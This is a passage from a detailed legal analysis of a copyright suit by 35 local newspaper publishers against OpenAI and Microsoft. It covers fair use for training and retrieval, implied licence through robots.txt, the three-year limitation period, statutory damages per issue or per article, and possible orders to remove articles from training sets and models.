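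The publishers could reply that collective licensing would solve the problem, and cite Microsoft's planned marketplace as evidence that such licensing is developing. However, Microsoft planned the marketplace to pay for content that AI products use in their answers, so it is better evidence of lost fees for retrieval than for training.

### A market flooded with machine-written text

Judge Chhabria put forward the theory of dilution in Kadrey. Suppose people use a language model to produce thousands of cheap novels that don't copy any particular book but together take sales from human novelists. Under this theory, the lost sales count against the company that trained the model, because it used the novelists' own books to make the competition possible.

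The US Department of Justice criticised this reasoning at length in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September in support of OpenAI's position on training. It argues that Judge Chhabria conflated two uses: training, which copies whole works but shows them to nobody, and the model's output, which reaches the public but usually does not resemble any one work. In its view, competition from works that are not substantially similar to the original does not count as harm.

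Its lawyers use the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. They say that by Judge Chhabria's logic, Didion would have owed Hemingway for everything she later published. The comparison is a little unfair to Judge Chhabria, who was concerned that a machine can produce enough text to flood a market, which one novelist cannot do.

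Local news seems open to dilution. A website could run recordings of council meetings through a language model and publish a report on every town in New Hampshire, competing with the Concord Monitor for advertising and search traffic. It could not use the model to produce stories that depend on a reporter finding something out, such as why the police chief resigned.

The publishers would find it harder to link this competition to the copying of their own articles. Their text makes up about 0.08% of C4, and a model trained without it would write council reports just as well. They could answer that courts consider what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did, so OpenAI should not escape liability because each paper's contribution was small. Sag argues that the difficulty is a reason to reject the theory, because individual copyrights are a poor tool for dealing with a speculative,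 collective harm.

None of the four harms listed in the publishers' complaint is clearly about dilution. To show dilution, the publishers would need evidence of machine-written competitors in their towns, and ideally of advertisers or readers who had switched to them.

### The government, the outside briefs and the Copyright Office

In its brief, the US Department of Justice says that limits on AI training would harm national security and help foreign competitors. It also warns that licence fees would leave training to the largest technology companies, and that most of the money would go to old mainstream media because those outlets have published the most text.

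If AI companies paid $1 billion for a collection like C4 and divided the money by number of tokens, all 35 local publishers together would get only about $830,000. To get a larger share, they would need a system that paid more for original reporting than for ordinary web text. In its brief, the government notes that the president has encouraged Congress to consider collective rights systems. These could help small papers bargain, but would not settle when AI companies must have a licence.

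Judge Stein does not have to follow the government's view. Ross pointed it out to the Philadelphia appeals court, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not help Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled against Ross on 29 September.

Many others filed friend-of-the-court briefs, in which people outside a case offer the judge their views. On 30 October, OpenAI published extracts from 20 submissions supporting fair use for training, including the government's. According to Rijo, the filers included library associations, the American Council of the Blind, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the investment firm Khosla Ventures and the Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist Ron Suskind. The technology trade group CCIA argued that developers analyse works during training and do not distribute them.

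OpenAI chose the extracts and included none from briefs supporting the news organisations, so they are a poor guide to how outside opinion is divided. They do show that support for fair use extends well beyond AI companies, to groups whose members read, lend or write for a living.

The US Copyright Office took a different view in a May 2025 report on AI training, concluding that some training would be fair use and some would not. In its view, companies that use vast amounts of copyrighted work to produce competing material go beyond the established limits of fair use, especially if they obtained the works illegally. It accepted dilution as a form of market harm, and thought lost licensing fees should count where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop.

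The Trump administration dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, the day after the report came out, and she was still challenging her removal when the Justice Department filed its brief. The department calls the report's reasoning "threadbare" and says courts owe the report no deference. Judges may still find the report persuasive, and the same is true of the department's brief. The report is useful to local papers because it considers licensing and competition across a whole market, but it gives them no evidence that a particular paper lost anything.

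### Why retrieval may come out differently

OpenAI defends retrieval separately. It describes ChatGPT's browsing tool as a research assistant that reads several pages, picks out the facts and writes an original answer with links to its sources. OpenAI compares this with cases in which courts allowed copying to reach unprotected material. In one, a company wanted public property records stored in a copyrighted database program, and the court said the company could copy protected parts of the program if it had no other way to extract the records.

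That is a good argument for a question about museum opening hours, which ChatGPT might answer from any of a dozen pages. It is less convincing when ChatGPT describes a zoning hearing that only one reporter attended, because the chatbot then serves the same purpose as the newspaper for the same reader on the same day.

In 2013, a trial judge in the same Manhattan courthouse rejected a fair use defence from Meltwater, a media monitoring company that copied Associated Press stories from the web and sent its customers headlines and extracts. The judge thought this served the same purpose as the original news. OpenAI can argue that Meltwater sent out the AP's own words while ChatGPT mostly writes new sentences, so how comparable the cases are depends partly on how closely ChatGPT's answers follow the articles.

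Some who think training is fair doubt that retrieval is. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked on 29 October to file a brief supporting neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation considers OpenAI's training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers. The Copyright Office also thought retrieval less likely to be transformative when the system produces summaries of works such as news articles. The Justice Department confined its argument to training.

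The publishers' claims about retrieval would still face two difficulties. Copyright does not protect the facts in a fetched article. OpenAI can also point out that in most disputed cases it received only a snippet from Bing, which is much closer to what the appeals court allowed Google to show. The publishers' best examples would be recent exclusives that ChatGPT fetched in full and followed closely in its answer.

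### Whether newspapers gave permission by doing nothing

OpenAI's fallback argument for retrieval, which does not depend on fair use, is that news organisations gave it an implied licence, meaning permission that a court infers from conduct. When OpenAI introduced browsing in 2023, it published the name its tool uses when requesting a page and instructions for blocking the tool in robots.txt. It argues that a publisher who knows how to block the tool and does not do so has consented. The Times waited nearly a year to block it.

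OpenAI relies on Field v. Google, a 2006 decision in Nevada about a writer who knew how to stop Google from showing stored copies of his web pages but chose not to. It also notes that search engines have crawled the web on this basis for decades, and that the news organisations use web scrapers themselves.

The news organisations reply that copyright is not an "opt out" system, PayAuthors reports. A company normally needs permission before it copies, and owners do not lose their rights by failing to object. The organisations say they did object, through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

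The Meltwater decision supports the newspapers, since the judge also rejected an implied licence. She was concerned that robots.txt could not distinguish between different uses of a page. OpenAI says this is no longer true, because it gives its crawlers separate names so a site can allow one and block another.

The argument looks weaker against small local papers than against the Times. OpenAI says the older plaintiffs knew about its tool, or had reason to know. The six people who put out the Mountain Home News may never have heard of the tool. OpenAI would need evidence of what each publisher knew, or a ruling that its public announcement was enough. After 24 June 2026, it could hardly claim to believe that the publishers consented.

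Bing's snippets make it even harder to infer consent, because allowing a search engine to list a page is weak evidence of agreeing to a chatbot's use of it. A paper that blocks OpenAI's tool would presumably still appear in Bing's results, and Bing could pass the snippets to OpenAI. To prevent that, the paper might have to limit what Bing shows and risk losing readers who find it through Bing.

Even if OpenAI won completely on this argument, the argument would cover only pages that its browsing tool copied before a publisher blocked the tool. It would not cover GPT-3's training collections, which OpenAI assembled from web pages dating from 2019 or earlier, before it offered publishers any such way to refuse.

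### What fair use would do to the claim about bylines

A ruling that training is fair use could defeat most of the claim that OpenAI removed bylines and copyright notices, even though fair use is not a direct defence to that claim. If training is fair use, it involves no infringement that the removal could help or hide.

If Judge Stein found training fair but retrieval unfair, the five registered publishers could keep suing over fetched articles covered by their registrations. The other 30 would have to show that OpenAI removed identifying details from fetched pages or from the chatbot's answers, and had reason to know that this would help or hide infringement. That would be difficult if the answers linked to the papers' own websites.

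A ruling that training was not fair use would help all 35. On the bylines claim, it would give them an infringement to point to, but they would still need to prove what OpenAI intended and knew.

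## Whether the suit was filed in time

Apart from fair use, OpenAI and Microsoft could argue that the publishers waited too long. Section 507(b) of the Copyright Act gives a copyright owner three years to sue "after the claim accrued". The publishers sued on 24 June 2026, but their best evidence concerns GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. They can sue over the training of those models only if the three years began long after the copying.

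The limit applies to any suit under title 17 of the US Code. That title includes section 1202, so the limit covers the claim about removed bylines as well as both infringement counts.

### When the three years begin

Federal courts in New York use the discovery rule, under which the three-year period begins when the owner discovers the infringement or "with due diligence should have discovered" it. They use this rule because a period that always began on the day of the copying could end before the owner learned of the claim. If, for example, OpenAI copied a Concord Monitor story in 2019 but a careful publisher would not have found out until December 2023, the Monitor's owner would have until December 2026 to sue.

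Under the standard Judge Stein set out in his April 2025 opinion for the Southern District of New York, the defendant has to prove that the owner should have known sooner. Owners have no general duty to police the internet, and failing to run a search they could have run does not by itself start the limitations period. The defendant must point to specific facts that would have prompted a careful owner to look. In Michael Grecco Productions v. RADesign, a 2024 case about a photographer, the New York appeals court refused to apply a stricter test to "sophisticated" copyright owners.

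The Supreme Court has not decided whether the discovery rule is correct. In Warner Chappell v. Nealy, also from 2024, a music producer sued over uses of his songs going back ten years. The Court assumed that the rule made his claims timely, because nobody had asked it to decide that point. It held, by six votes to three, that an owner with a timely claim can recover money no matter how old the infringement is. The New York appeals court had limited recovery to the three years before a suit, so the decision helps the publishers if the discovery rule applies to them.

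Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, thought the Copyright Act almost certainly does not allow a discovery rule except in cases of fraud or concealment. Later that month the Court declined to hear Hearst Newspapers v. Martinelli, which raised that question directly, so Judge Stein must keep applying the rule. If the Supreme Court adopted Gorsuch's view, the publishers would probably lose their claims over anything copied before 24 June 2023, three years before they sued, unless they could prove concealment.

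### Which models fall on each side of the cutoff

| Date | Event | More than three years before the suit? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 and describes how it built WebText | Yes |
| May 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 and names Common Crawl as a source | Yes |
| Late 2021 | OpenAI trains GPT-3.5 | Yes |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Yes |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot | Yes |
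| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Yes |
| 19 April 2023 | The Washington Post publishes a tool for looking up websites in C4 | Yes |
| May 2023 | OpenAI adds web browsing to ChatGPT | Yes |
| 24 June 2023 | Cutoff | Exactly three years |
| November 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 Turbo | No |
| 27 December 2023 | The New York Times sues | No |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | No |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | No |

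Without the discovery rule, the five registered publishers could not sue over the copying done to train GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They might also lose part of their claim about later models, because the deadline depends on when OpenAI made a copy, not when it released the model. GPT-4 Turbo came out less than five months after the cutoff, so OpenAI may have gathered much of the model's training text before the cutoff.

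The time limit could hurt the other 30 publishers more, because their best evidence that OpenAI removed bylines concerns WebText, a training collection OpenAI built at least six years before they sued. If the limit barred that part of the claim, they would have to rely on weaker evidence about later collections.

### How Judge Stein treated the same defence in 2025

OpenAI has already argued that the New York Times and the Daily News group sued too late. The Times sued in December 2023, so OpenAI had to show that the newspaper should have known about the copying by December 2020. For the Daily News group, which sued in April 2024, the date was April 2021.

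OpenAI argued that the contents of its training data were common knowledge by then. It cited, for example, Microsoft's May 2020 announcement of the supercomputer it had built for OpenAI, which described models that learn from billions of public web pages. It also cited a November 2020 article in the Times itself, where the reporter Cade Metz wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet.

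Judge Stein did not think Microsoft's announcement or Metz's article was enough. OpenAI had not explained why the newspapers would have come across the announcement. The article described copying from the internet in general, while the newspapers were suing over copying of their own work. He also rejected the argument that a sophisticated publisher like the Times should have acted sooner.

The ruling was provisional. Judge Stein was deciding only whether to dismiss the claims at the outset, when even "some doubt" about the dates favours the plaintiff. McCarthy pointed out in *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling* that the judge left open the possibility that later evidence would show undue delay.

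OpenAI does not seem to have pressed the point since. It did not argue the time limit in its September 2026 request for summary judgment against the news organisations, or in its separate brief against the book authors. It may not have given up on the argument, since a jury often has to decide what a newspaper knew and when.

### What had changed by June 2023

The local publishers sued more than two years after the Daily News group, so much more was public by their cutoff. In its summary of the April 2025 ruling, Loeb & Loeb stressed how few articles about OpenAI's products existed in 2019 and 2020. By the local papers' cutoff in June 2023, ChatGPT had been available for nearly seven months and had passed 100 million users. Judge Stein noted the older plaintiffs' allegation that its release in November 2022 had made OpenAI "a household name". That allegation helped the Times, whose cutoff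 was almost two years before the release, but it hurts the local papers, whose cutoff came after it.

News companies were also complaining about AI training by then. In February 2023 Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, said publicly that anyone using its journalists' work to train AI should license it. In April the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, issued principles calling for AI companies to get permission and pay. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably want to know which of the 35 publishers belonged to the alliance and what the alliance had sent them.

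The Washington Post's tool is probably OpenAI's best evidence. It accompanied an article about the websites in C4, the filtered set of web pages that the publishers' consultant later searched. beSpacific's *Inside the secret list of websites* (2023) reproduced the opening of the article on 19 April 2023, under a headline that named ChatGPT. According to Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, written by two people who worked on the project, the tool covered about 15 million web domains. Readers could enter a site's address to see whether it was in C4 and how much of its text was there.

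Owners of small websites used it straight away. In *19th April 2023*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reported that he had looked up his blog that day and found 189,767 tokens. By the consultant's count, 24 of the 35 publishers have more text than that in C4, though some spread it across many websites. Quaker Ranter's *Yes, you could type Quaker queries into the ChatGPT typing monkey* (2023) ranked small Quaker sites by token count. The blogger noticed that the data was Google's but assumed that other companies' chatbots used similar material.

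If the tool's release started the limitation period for the publishers, they had until 19 April 2026 to sue over earlier copying. They filed about nine weeks after that date.

That would be a harsh result, and several facts weigh against it. The tool showed what was in Google's C4 dataset, so a publisher could not have learned from it alone that OpenAI had copied anything. The publisher would also have needed to know that C4 came from Common Crawl and that OpenAI had used Common Crawl for GPT-3. OpenAI had disclosed its use of Common Crawl in 2020, but in a technical paper that few newspaper editors would have read. If an article in the Times did not put the Times itself on notice, the three employees of the Rye Record would not automatically be on notice because of an article in the Washington Post.

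Unlike Metz's article, which named no newspaper's work, the Post's tool gave a figure for each website. An editor who used it in April 2023 and saw more than a million tokens next to the paper's name would have had an obvious reason to ask whether OpenAI had the same text. OpenAI would still need evidence that a particular publisher saw the tool or should have seen it.

The answer could also vary by publisher. Ogden has a great deal of text in C4, but The New Mexican has almost none and would have had little reason for concern even if it had looked itself up.

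The tool showed even less about the missing bylines, because it gave counts for whole websites, not the articles themselves. A publisher could have known in 2023 that its stories were in a training collection without knowing that software had stripped out its reporters' names. But OpenAI had named its extraction programs in 2019, so a publisher that investigated the copying could have looked up what those programs left out.

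### The publishers' argument about secrecy

Richner Communications and the other publishers say they could not have found out earlier that their work was in OpenAI's training data. In paragraphs 117 and 118 of the complaint, they allege that OpenAI's secrecy "effectively made it impossible" for owners to learn whether their work was included. They say they discovered "years later" that it was, but do not say when or how.

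Each publisher will probably have to say under oath when it learned of the copying. One that first learned of it from the Times's suit in December 2023 would be in a good position, because its three years to sue would run until December 2026. A May 2023 email in which an editor complained that ChatGPT had learned from the paper's stories would be damaging.

The secrecy argument is strongest for GPT-4, because OpenAI publicly declined to describe that model's training data. It is weaker for GPT-2, since the publishers themselves say that OpenAI published "substantial information" about how it developed its first two models. OpenAI also released a list of the 1,000 websites that appeared most often in WebText, although a small paper would probably not have been on it.

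The publishers' own evidence is another difficulty for them, because their consultant searched collections that outsiders had documented by 2021. OpenAI can argue that a consultant could have run the same searches then. The publishers can reply that the law does not require an owner to search without a reason, and that hardly any newspaper had one before ChatGPT. That reply is good for 2021 but weaker for the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was already public.

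OpenAI would have a similar problem. If it argued that the Post's tool should have alerted the publishers, it would be treating C4 as a useful guide to its own data, but it has a strong reason to call C4 a poor guide when the publishers use it to prove copying. Its lawyers can make both arguments as alternatives, but each makes the other less persuasive.

The older cases give the publishers some support. Even with a court's help, the News Plaintiffs have been fighting since 2024 to search OpenAI's training data properly, so a local paper could hardly have confirmed in 2023 that its articles were there. However, the discovery rule does not let a copyright owner wait for certainty, and disputes from 2024 onwards do not explain why a publisher failed to ask questions before June 2023.

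Judge Stein would probably not dismiss the older claims early on, since the complaint does not show when any publisher learned of the copying. But the defence that the suit was filed too late is stronger here than it was in the Times's case, because OpenAI can point to several months when ChatGPT was famous and publishers were openly worried about it.

### Whether each new copy starts a new three years

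The publishers also have an argument that does not depend on what they knew. In Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (2014), the Supreme Court said that each infringing act has its own three-year period for filing suit. A copyright owner who is too late to sue over an old copy can still sue over a new one, but the new copy does not revive the claim over the old one.

Suppose OpenAI copied a 2018 Concord Monitor story to train GPT-3 in 2020 and copied it again in 2025 to train GPT-5. Even if the paper's owner could no longer sue over the first copy, it would have until at least 2028 to sue over the second.

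The publishers make allegations that fit this approach. They say OpenAI and Microsoft must keep updating their models and have repeated the copying and removal of bylines "over and over and over again". But they allege only on information and belief that OpenAI still uses the old collections and similar extraction tools, and their token counts stop in 2019.

Some acts count as new copying more clearly than others. Fetching an article from a newspaper's website again makes a new copy, and so does duplicating a stored collection to train another model. Keeping an old collection on a server is harder to treat as new infringement, because the company made that copy years ago. Installing a model on another server would count as new copying only if the model contains a copy of the article, which the publishers have yet to prove.

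Timeliness is easiest to show for retrieval. If ChatGPT fetched a newspaper's page in 2025, the claim over that copy is in time regardless of what the publisher knew in 2023. The same is true of an infringing answer that ChatGPT or Copilot gave a user after the cutoff.

Claims about the newest models are safe from the time limit but could take longest to reach a ruling. In December 2025 Judge Stein paused Ziff Davis's claims about models that were not already part of the consolidated litigation, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI’s alleged circumvention* (2025). OpenAI lists seven models as at issue in the book authors' case, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and it released four of them before June 2023. If Judge Stein treated the local publishers' claims the same way, the publishers would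 have to argue first about the older models, whose claims are most at risk from the time limit.

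## What the court could award or order

The publishers ask for unspecified damages, a permanent ban on the conduct they allege, the removal of registered articles from the companies' models and training sets, and their legal costs. By comparison, the nine regional papers that sued in November 2025 want more than $10 billion, Infrastructure Brief (2025) reported, and The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) refers to "billions of dollars" in damages. These figures do not bind the court, because an award depends on the evidence and on limits in the Copyright Act.

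A publisher that wins can recover its proven losses and the defendant's proven gains, or it can take statutory damages, an amount within a range set by Congress, without proving any loss. It can choose at any time before final judgment.

### Actual damages and profits

Section 504 of the U.S. Code's *Copyrights* (2024) lets a copyright owner recover its losses plus any profits the infringer made from the infringement, without counting the same money twice. A local paper's losses would mainly be unpaid licence fees and income from readers lost to chatbots. In On Davis v. The Gap (2001), the New York appeals court accepted an unpaid licence fee as a loss after an advertisement showed a designer's eyewear without permission.

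A copyright owner who seeks an infringer's profits has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer must then prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from something other than the copied work. But the revenue must have a reasonable connection to the infringement, and in the Gap case the court would not let the designer start from the company's total sales for that reason. So the publishers might not be able to count all of the $2 billion a month they say OpenAI takes in. OpenAI could also argue that it has no profits to hand over if it spends more than it earns.

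The publishers' share would probably be small anyway. By the rough estimate from C4, the five registered publishers' text made up about one in 33,000 of the tokens GPT-3 processed. The same share of OpenAI's annual revenue, at $2 billion a month, is about $730,000 before deducting expenses. A court wouldn't have to divide revenue by token, but OpenAI would probably propose something similar. Statutory damages would therefore probably be worth more to any publisher that qualifies for them.

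### Statutory damages for infringement

Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves it had no reason to think it was infringing. OpenAI would struggle to qualify for the $200 minimum, because the publishers say every page carried a copyright notice, and the Copyright Act generally rules out an innocence defence for anyone who had access to a copy with a notice.

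Awards vary widely within this range. In Bryant v. Media Right, a case about two music albums, the copyright owners got $2,400 in total, according to Goldman's *Record Album Only Supports One Statutory Damages Award*. In 2013 a Manhattan jury gave the photographer Daniel Morel the maximum, $1.2 million for eight pictures of the Haiti earthquake that Agence France-Presse and Getty Images had used without permission.

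An owner gets one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it. If OpenAI trained six models on one Concord Monitor story and ChatGPT repeated the story 1,000 times, the paper's owner would get a single award. If OpenAI and Microsoft were jointly liable for the copying, they would owe that award together. Microsoft could owe a separate award for infringement it alone committed, such as repeating the story in a Copilot answer.

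### An issue or an article

For statutory damages, "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work constitute one work". A newspaper issue is a compilation of articles, so OpenAI could argue that an issue with 50 stories qualifies for only one award, rather than 50. Congress never defined "work", as the Harvard Law Review pointed out in its comment on the album case, *Bryant v. Media Right Productions, Inc* (2011).

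The table is an illustration, not an estimate for any of the publishers. It assumes a daily paper with five years of issues (1,825), each containing 50 articles that the paper owns and registered in time, and a defendant that infringed every one of those articles.

| Rate per work | One award per issue (1,825) | One award per article (91,250) |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $1.4 million | $68.4 million |
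| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $54.8 million | $2.7 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $273.8 million | $13.7 billion |

Counting by article instead of by issue multiplies the award by 50. Moving from the lowest to the highest ordinary rate multiplies it by only 40, so the minimum by article is higher than the ordinary maximum by issue. A judge who chose to count by article would therefore set a minimum award of $68 million before the jury considered how badly OpenAI had behaved. A finding of wilfulness could raise the award further, but the jury could still choose a low rate.

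The news plaintiffs who sued earlier have asked Judge Stein to count damages per article, PPC Land reported. Rijo wrote on 2 November that a decision was still pending. At $750 per article, damages for the Times's roughly 6 million articles, published from 1928 to 2024, would come to about $4.5 billion. Counted per issue instead, damages for a daily paper, which would have printed roughly 35,400 issues in those years, would come to about $27 million at the same rate.

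In the album case, the New York appeals court allowed one award per album because the owners "chose to issue Albums", as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. The court rejected a test, used by some other appeals courts, based on whether each part of a compilation has its own economic value. That test would have helped newspapers, since a publisher can license a single article.

The album ruling may still help the publishers, because it depends on how the owner issued the work. In *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al* (2011), a music piracy case in the Southern District of New York, the judge allowed separate awards for songs that the record companies had also released as individual tracks. Newspapers similarly give each story its own web page, which readers can find and share without seeing the rest of the issue. The companies allegedly copied those pages rather than the printed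 paper.

OpenAI can reply that the registrations appear to cover printed issues, so the five registered publishers would be using the printed issue to sue and the web page to count their damages. The publishers probably have the better argument for stories they posted separately, but a story that appeared online only in a digital replica of the newspaper would be harder to count on its own.

OpenAI could not reduce the total by treating its training collection as one compilation. In WB Music v. RTV, a 2006 case, a company had put 13 songs belonging to other people on seven compact discs. The trial court made one award per disc, but the appeals court in New York held that an infringer's unauthorised compilation does not merge the owners' works into one, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

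Congress considered relaxing the compilation rule in 2008. The Association of Research Libraries published comments warning that the maximum award for copying a magazine with 100 photographs would rise from $150,000 to $15 million (ARL, 2008). Congress left the rule as it was.

### Works registered too late

Section 412 of the Copyright Act denies statutory damages and lawyers' fees to an owner who registered a published work after the infringement began, unless the owner registered it within three months of first publication. A paper that registered its issues every month would usually remain eligible for both. One that registered its 2018 issues in 2024, after learning about ChatGPT, could still sue but would have to prove its actual losses or the defendants' profits.

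If a paper registered a story only after it was first copied, later copying would probably not entitle the paper to statutory damages. Courts in New York generally treat a series of similar infringements by the same defendant as beginning with the first. If OpenAI copied a story for GPT-3, the paper registered it in 2024, and OpenAI copied it again for GPT-5, the paper might get another three years to sue over the second copy, but not statutory damages.

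The registration dates could greatly affect how much the infringement claims are worth, because the five registered publishers would have to compare those dates with the date OpenAI first copied each work.

The rules on legal fees are also one-sided. Section 505 lets a judge order the losing side to pay the winner's lawyers' fees, but section 412 can stop a publisher from recovering its own. If they lose, the five registered publishers could therefore have to pay part of OpenAI's or Microsoft's legal costs. The risk is probably modest, since judges consider whether the losing side's position was reasonable and the law on AI training is unsettled. A similar rule applies to the byline claim, so the other 30 publishers run a similar risk with OpenAI.

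### Damages for removing bylines and copyright notices

The amounts for Count III are higher. Section 1203 of Title 17 sets statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 "for each violation" of section 1202. Section 412 does not restrict these damages, and the rule about compilations applies only to copyright infringement. At the minimum rates, a newspaper could therefore receive more than three times as much for a section 1202 violation involving an unregistered article as for infringement of a registered one.

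If a court found that OpenAI unlawfully removed identifying details from 200,000 of the publishers' articles, and counted each article as one violation, the minimum award would be $500 million and the maximum $5 billion. If the minimum were divided in proportion to the publishers' tokens in C4, Ogden would get about $275 million and the Rye Record about $460,000. OpenAI alone would owe the money, because Count III does not name Microsoft.

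However, Congress did not define "violation." OpenAI might argue that running an extraction program over a whole collection was a single act. If a court found three such acts, one for each of three collections, and counted each once per publisher, there would be 105 violations across the 35 publishers. The minimum award would then total $262,500, compared with $500 million in the first calculation.

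In McClatchey v. Associated Press, a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled in 2007 that the news agency's sending of a photograph to its subscribers counted as one act, however many subscribers received it. That reasoning would prevent the publishers from multiplying their damages by the number of ChatGPT users. It would not settle whether processing 200,000 articles is one act or 200,000. Counting by article seems more natural because each article had its own title and byline, but a judge might hesitate to award half a billion dollars for details missing from private files.

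OpenAI could also challenge a very large award as unconstitutional. The Supreme Court held in 1919 that a penalty set by statute violates due process if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense". Courts defer heavily to Congress under that test, but OpenAI would have a good argument if a publisher had no measurable loss from a missing byline.

Section 1203 also lets a judge reduce or cancel the award if OpenAI proves that it had no reason to believe it was violating the law. This is unlikely to help OpenAI, because the publishers must show that it had reason to know the removal would assist or hide infringement to win Count III at all.

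### Whether the infringement was wilful

The five registered publishers must prove wilfulness to raise the maximum from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. Courts in New York ask whether the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the possibility. The publishers say in their complaint that wilfulness is "beyond dispute", but the evidence they cite is mixed.

The publishers rely most on the remark that training the leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible". They give two sources for it, and the one in their footnote is correct. The remark comes from OpenAI's *Written evidence* (2024) to the House of Lords committee, a company submission with no named author. The publishers cite no transcript for the Sam Altman testimony they mention earlier.

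The context also makes the remark less damaging. OpenAI explained that copyright covers "virtually every sort of human expression", including blog posts and scraps of software code. In the next paragraph, the company said it believed copyright law does not forbid training. The document is good evidence that OpenAI knew it was using copyrighted works, but it does not show that the company thought this was illegal. OpenAI also wrote it after training GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

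Richner Communications and the other publishers also cite a reported 2023 clash between Altman and Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, over a paper she had co-written. The paper mentioned criticism of ChatGPT and GPT-4, including over copyright. The dispute suggests that OpenAI's leaders knew about the criticism, but not that Altman agreed with it.

The copyright notices and terms of use on the newspapers' websites are more useful evidence, because visitors could see from them that someone claimed copyright in the articles. The strongest point is that OpenAI and Microsoft allegedly kept copying after other publishers sued them in 2023. By then both knew that newspapers objected.

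A company can know that someone objects to its copying without knowing that the copying is unlawful. If it reasonably believed the copying was fair use, it has a good defence against a claim of wilfulness. Since June 2025, OpenAI has been able to cite two California judges who found AI training highly transformative. Libraries, public broadcasters and nonprofit educational institutions have a stronger protection. In some circumstances they owe no statutory damages if they had reasonable grounds to believe their use was fair. OpenAI does not obviously fit that exception.

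Wilfulness would therefore probably depend on internal messages. If an OpenAI lawyer warned by email that copying news sites was likely to infringe, and an executive went ahead anyway, that would be much stronger evidence than the submission to the Lords. The publishers would also need separate evidence of what Microsoft's own staff knew or believed. They allege that Microsoft is "joined at the hip" with OpenAI, but that does not show its staff's knowledge or beliefs.

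### A permanent ban

To get an injunction, a court order to stop the infringement, a copyright owner must do more than prove infringement. Under the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in eBay v. MercExchange, the owner must show that it has suffered irreparable harm and that money would not adequately compensate for it. The judge also considers the hardship to each side and the public interest.

The publishers allege harm that money cannot repair, such as the loss of readers and reporters. OpenAI could answer that money would be enough, because newspapers license their articles and the publishers themselves complain about unpaid licensing fees. A judge might accept that argument for old articles in a training dataset but not for current reporting, since a weekly paper that closed while waiting for payment could not easily reopen.

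The publishers ask the court to ban "unlawful, unfair, and infringing conduct". A judge would have to be more precise, because an injunction must specify what the defendant may not do. For retrieval, the order could list the publishers' websites and forbid the companies from fetching their pages or showing more than a short extract. The companies could comply by blocking those addresses, but their systems might still retrieve copies of the articles from other sites.

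A ban on training would affect future models and would be fairly simple to follow if OpenAI can filter its data by website. It would not remove articles that existing models have memorized.

### Removing articles from training sets and models

For material already copied, the publishers ask for an order under section 503(b), which lets a court require the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies. Their request covers only registered works, so even a complete win would not specifically require OpenAI to remove articles by Ogden, CherryRoad or most of the other plaintiffs. Section 1203 lets a judge order changes to a product involved in removing bylines, but the publishers have not specifically asked for that.

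Removing articles from a training set is mostly a search problem. OpenAI would look for pages from the publishers' domains, compare their text with the registered articles and delete the matches. It would then have to find copies collected from other websites, as well as those in backups and in files that store the text as tokens. Old collections may lack web addresses for some pages, so OpenAI would need to find those pages by their wording.

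Removing a story from a trained model is harder, because any trace of the story is in parameters that the model also uses for other text. The surest method is to delete the model and train a new one without the story, but Altman has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

Researchers are working on a cheaper approach called machine unlearning. In one version, engineers train the model a little further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text. This can damage the model's performance on similar material, and the text may return if someone changes the prompt or trains the model again. Testing is also difficult, because failing to extract an article does not prove that it is gone.

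OpenAI could instead add a filter that checks each answer and blocks passages from registered articles. That would protect the newspapers from much verbatim copying, but it would leave any copy inside the model. The filter could therefore satisfy an order meant to keep those passages out of answers, but not one meant to remove the copy.

Judges have discretion over these remedies. The House committee that explained section 503(b) wrote that a court could dispose of infringing items in a way that would "avoid needless waste". Destroying a model that hundreds of millions of people use, because it memorized a few hundred local stories, would be hard to justify under that approach. An order to delete the newspapers' articles from stored collections and block them in answers seems more likely. No order could retrieve the copies of GPT-2 that other people have downloaded since OpenAI released it.

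### The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement

The best-known payment for past copying is the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in September 2025 to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit by book authors. The settlement covered about 480,000 books at roughly $3,000 each before lawyers' fees, four times the statutory minimum.

That rate cannot simply be applied to news. The five registered publishers have roughly 18,000 pages in C4, so at $3,000 a page they would receive about $54 million. But a book might have 90,000 words, which makes the authors' rate only about three cents a word. At that rate, the five publishers would get around $190,000. The $54 million figure depends on each article being a separate work with a timely registration, which the publishers have yet to establish.

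Anthropic settled to avoid a trial over piracy rather than to buy a licence to train. Judge Alsup's fair use ruling did not cover its library of pirated books, the authors had a certified class, and the maximum damages for wilful infringement would have been more than $70 billion.

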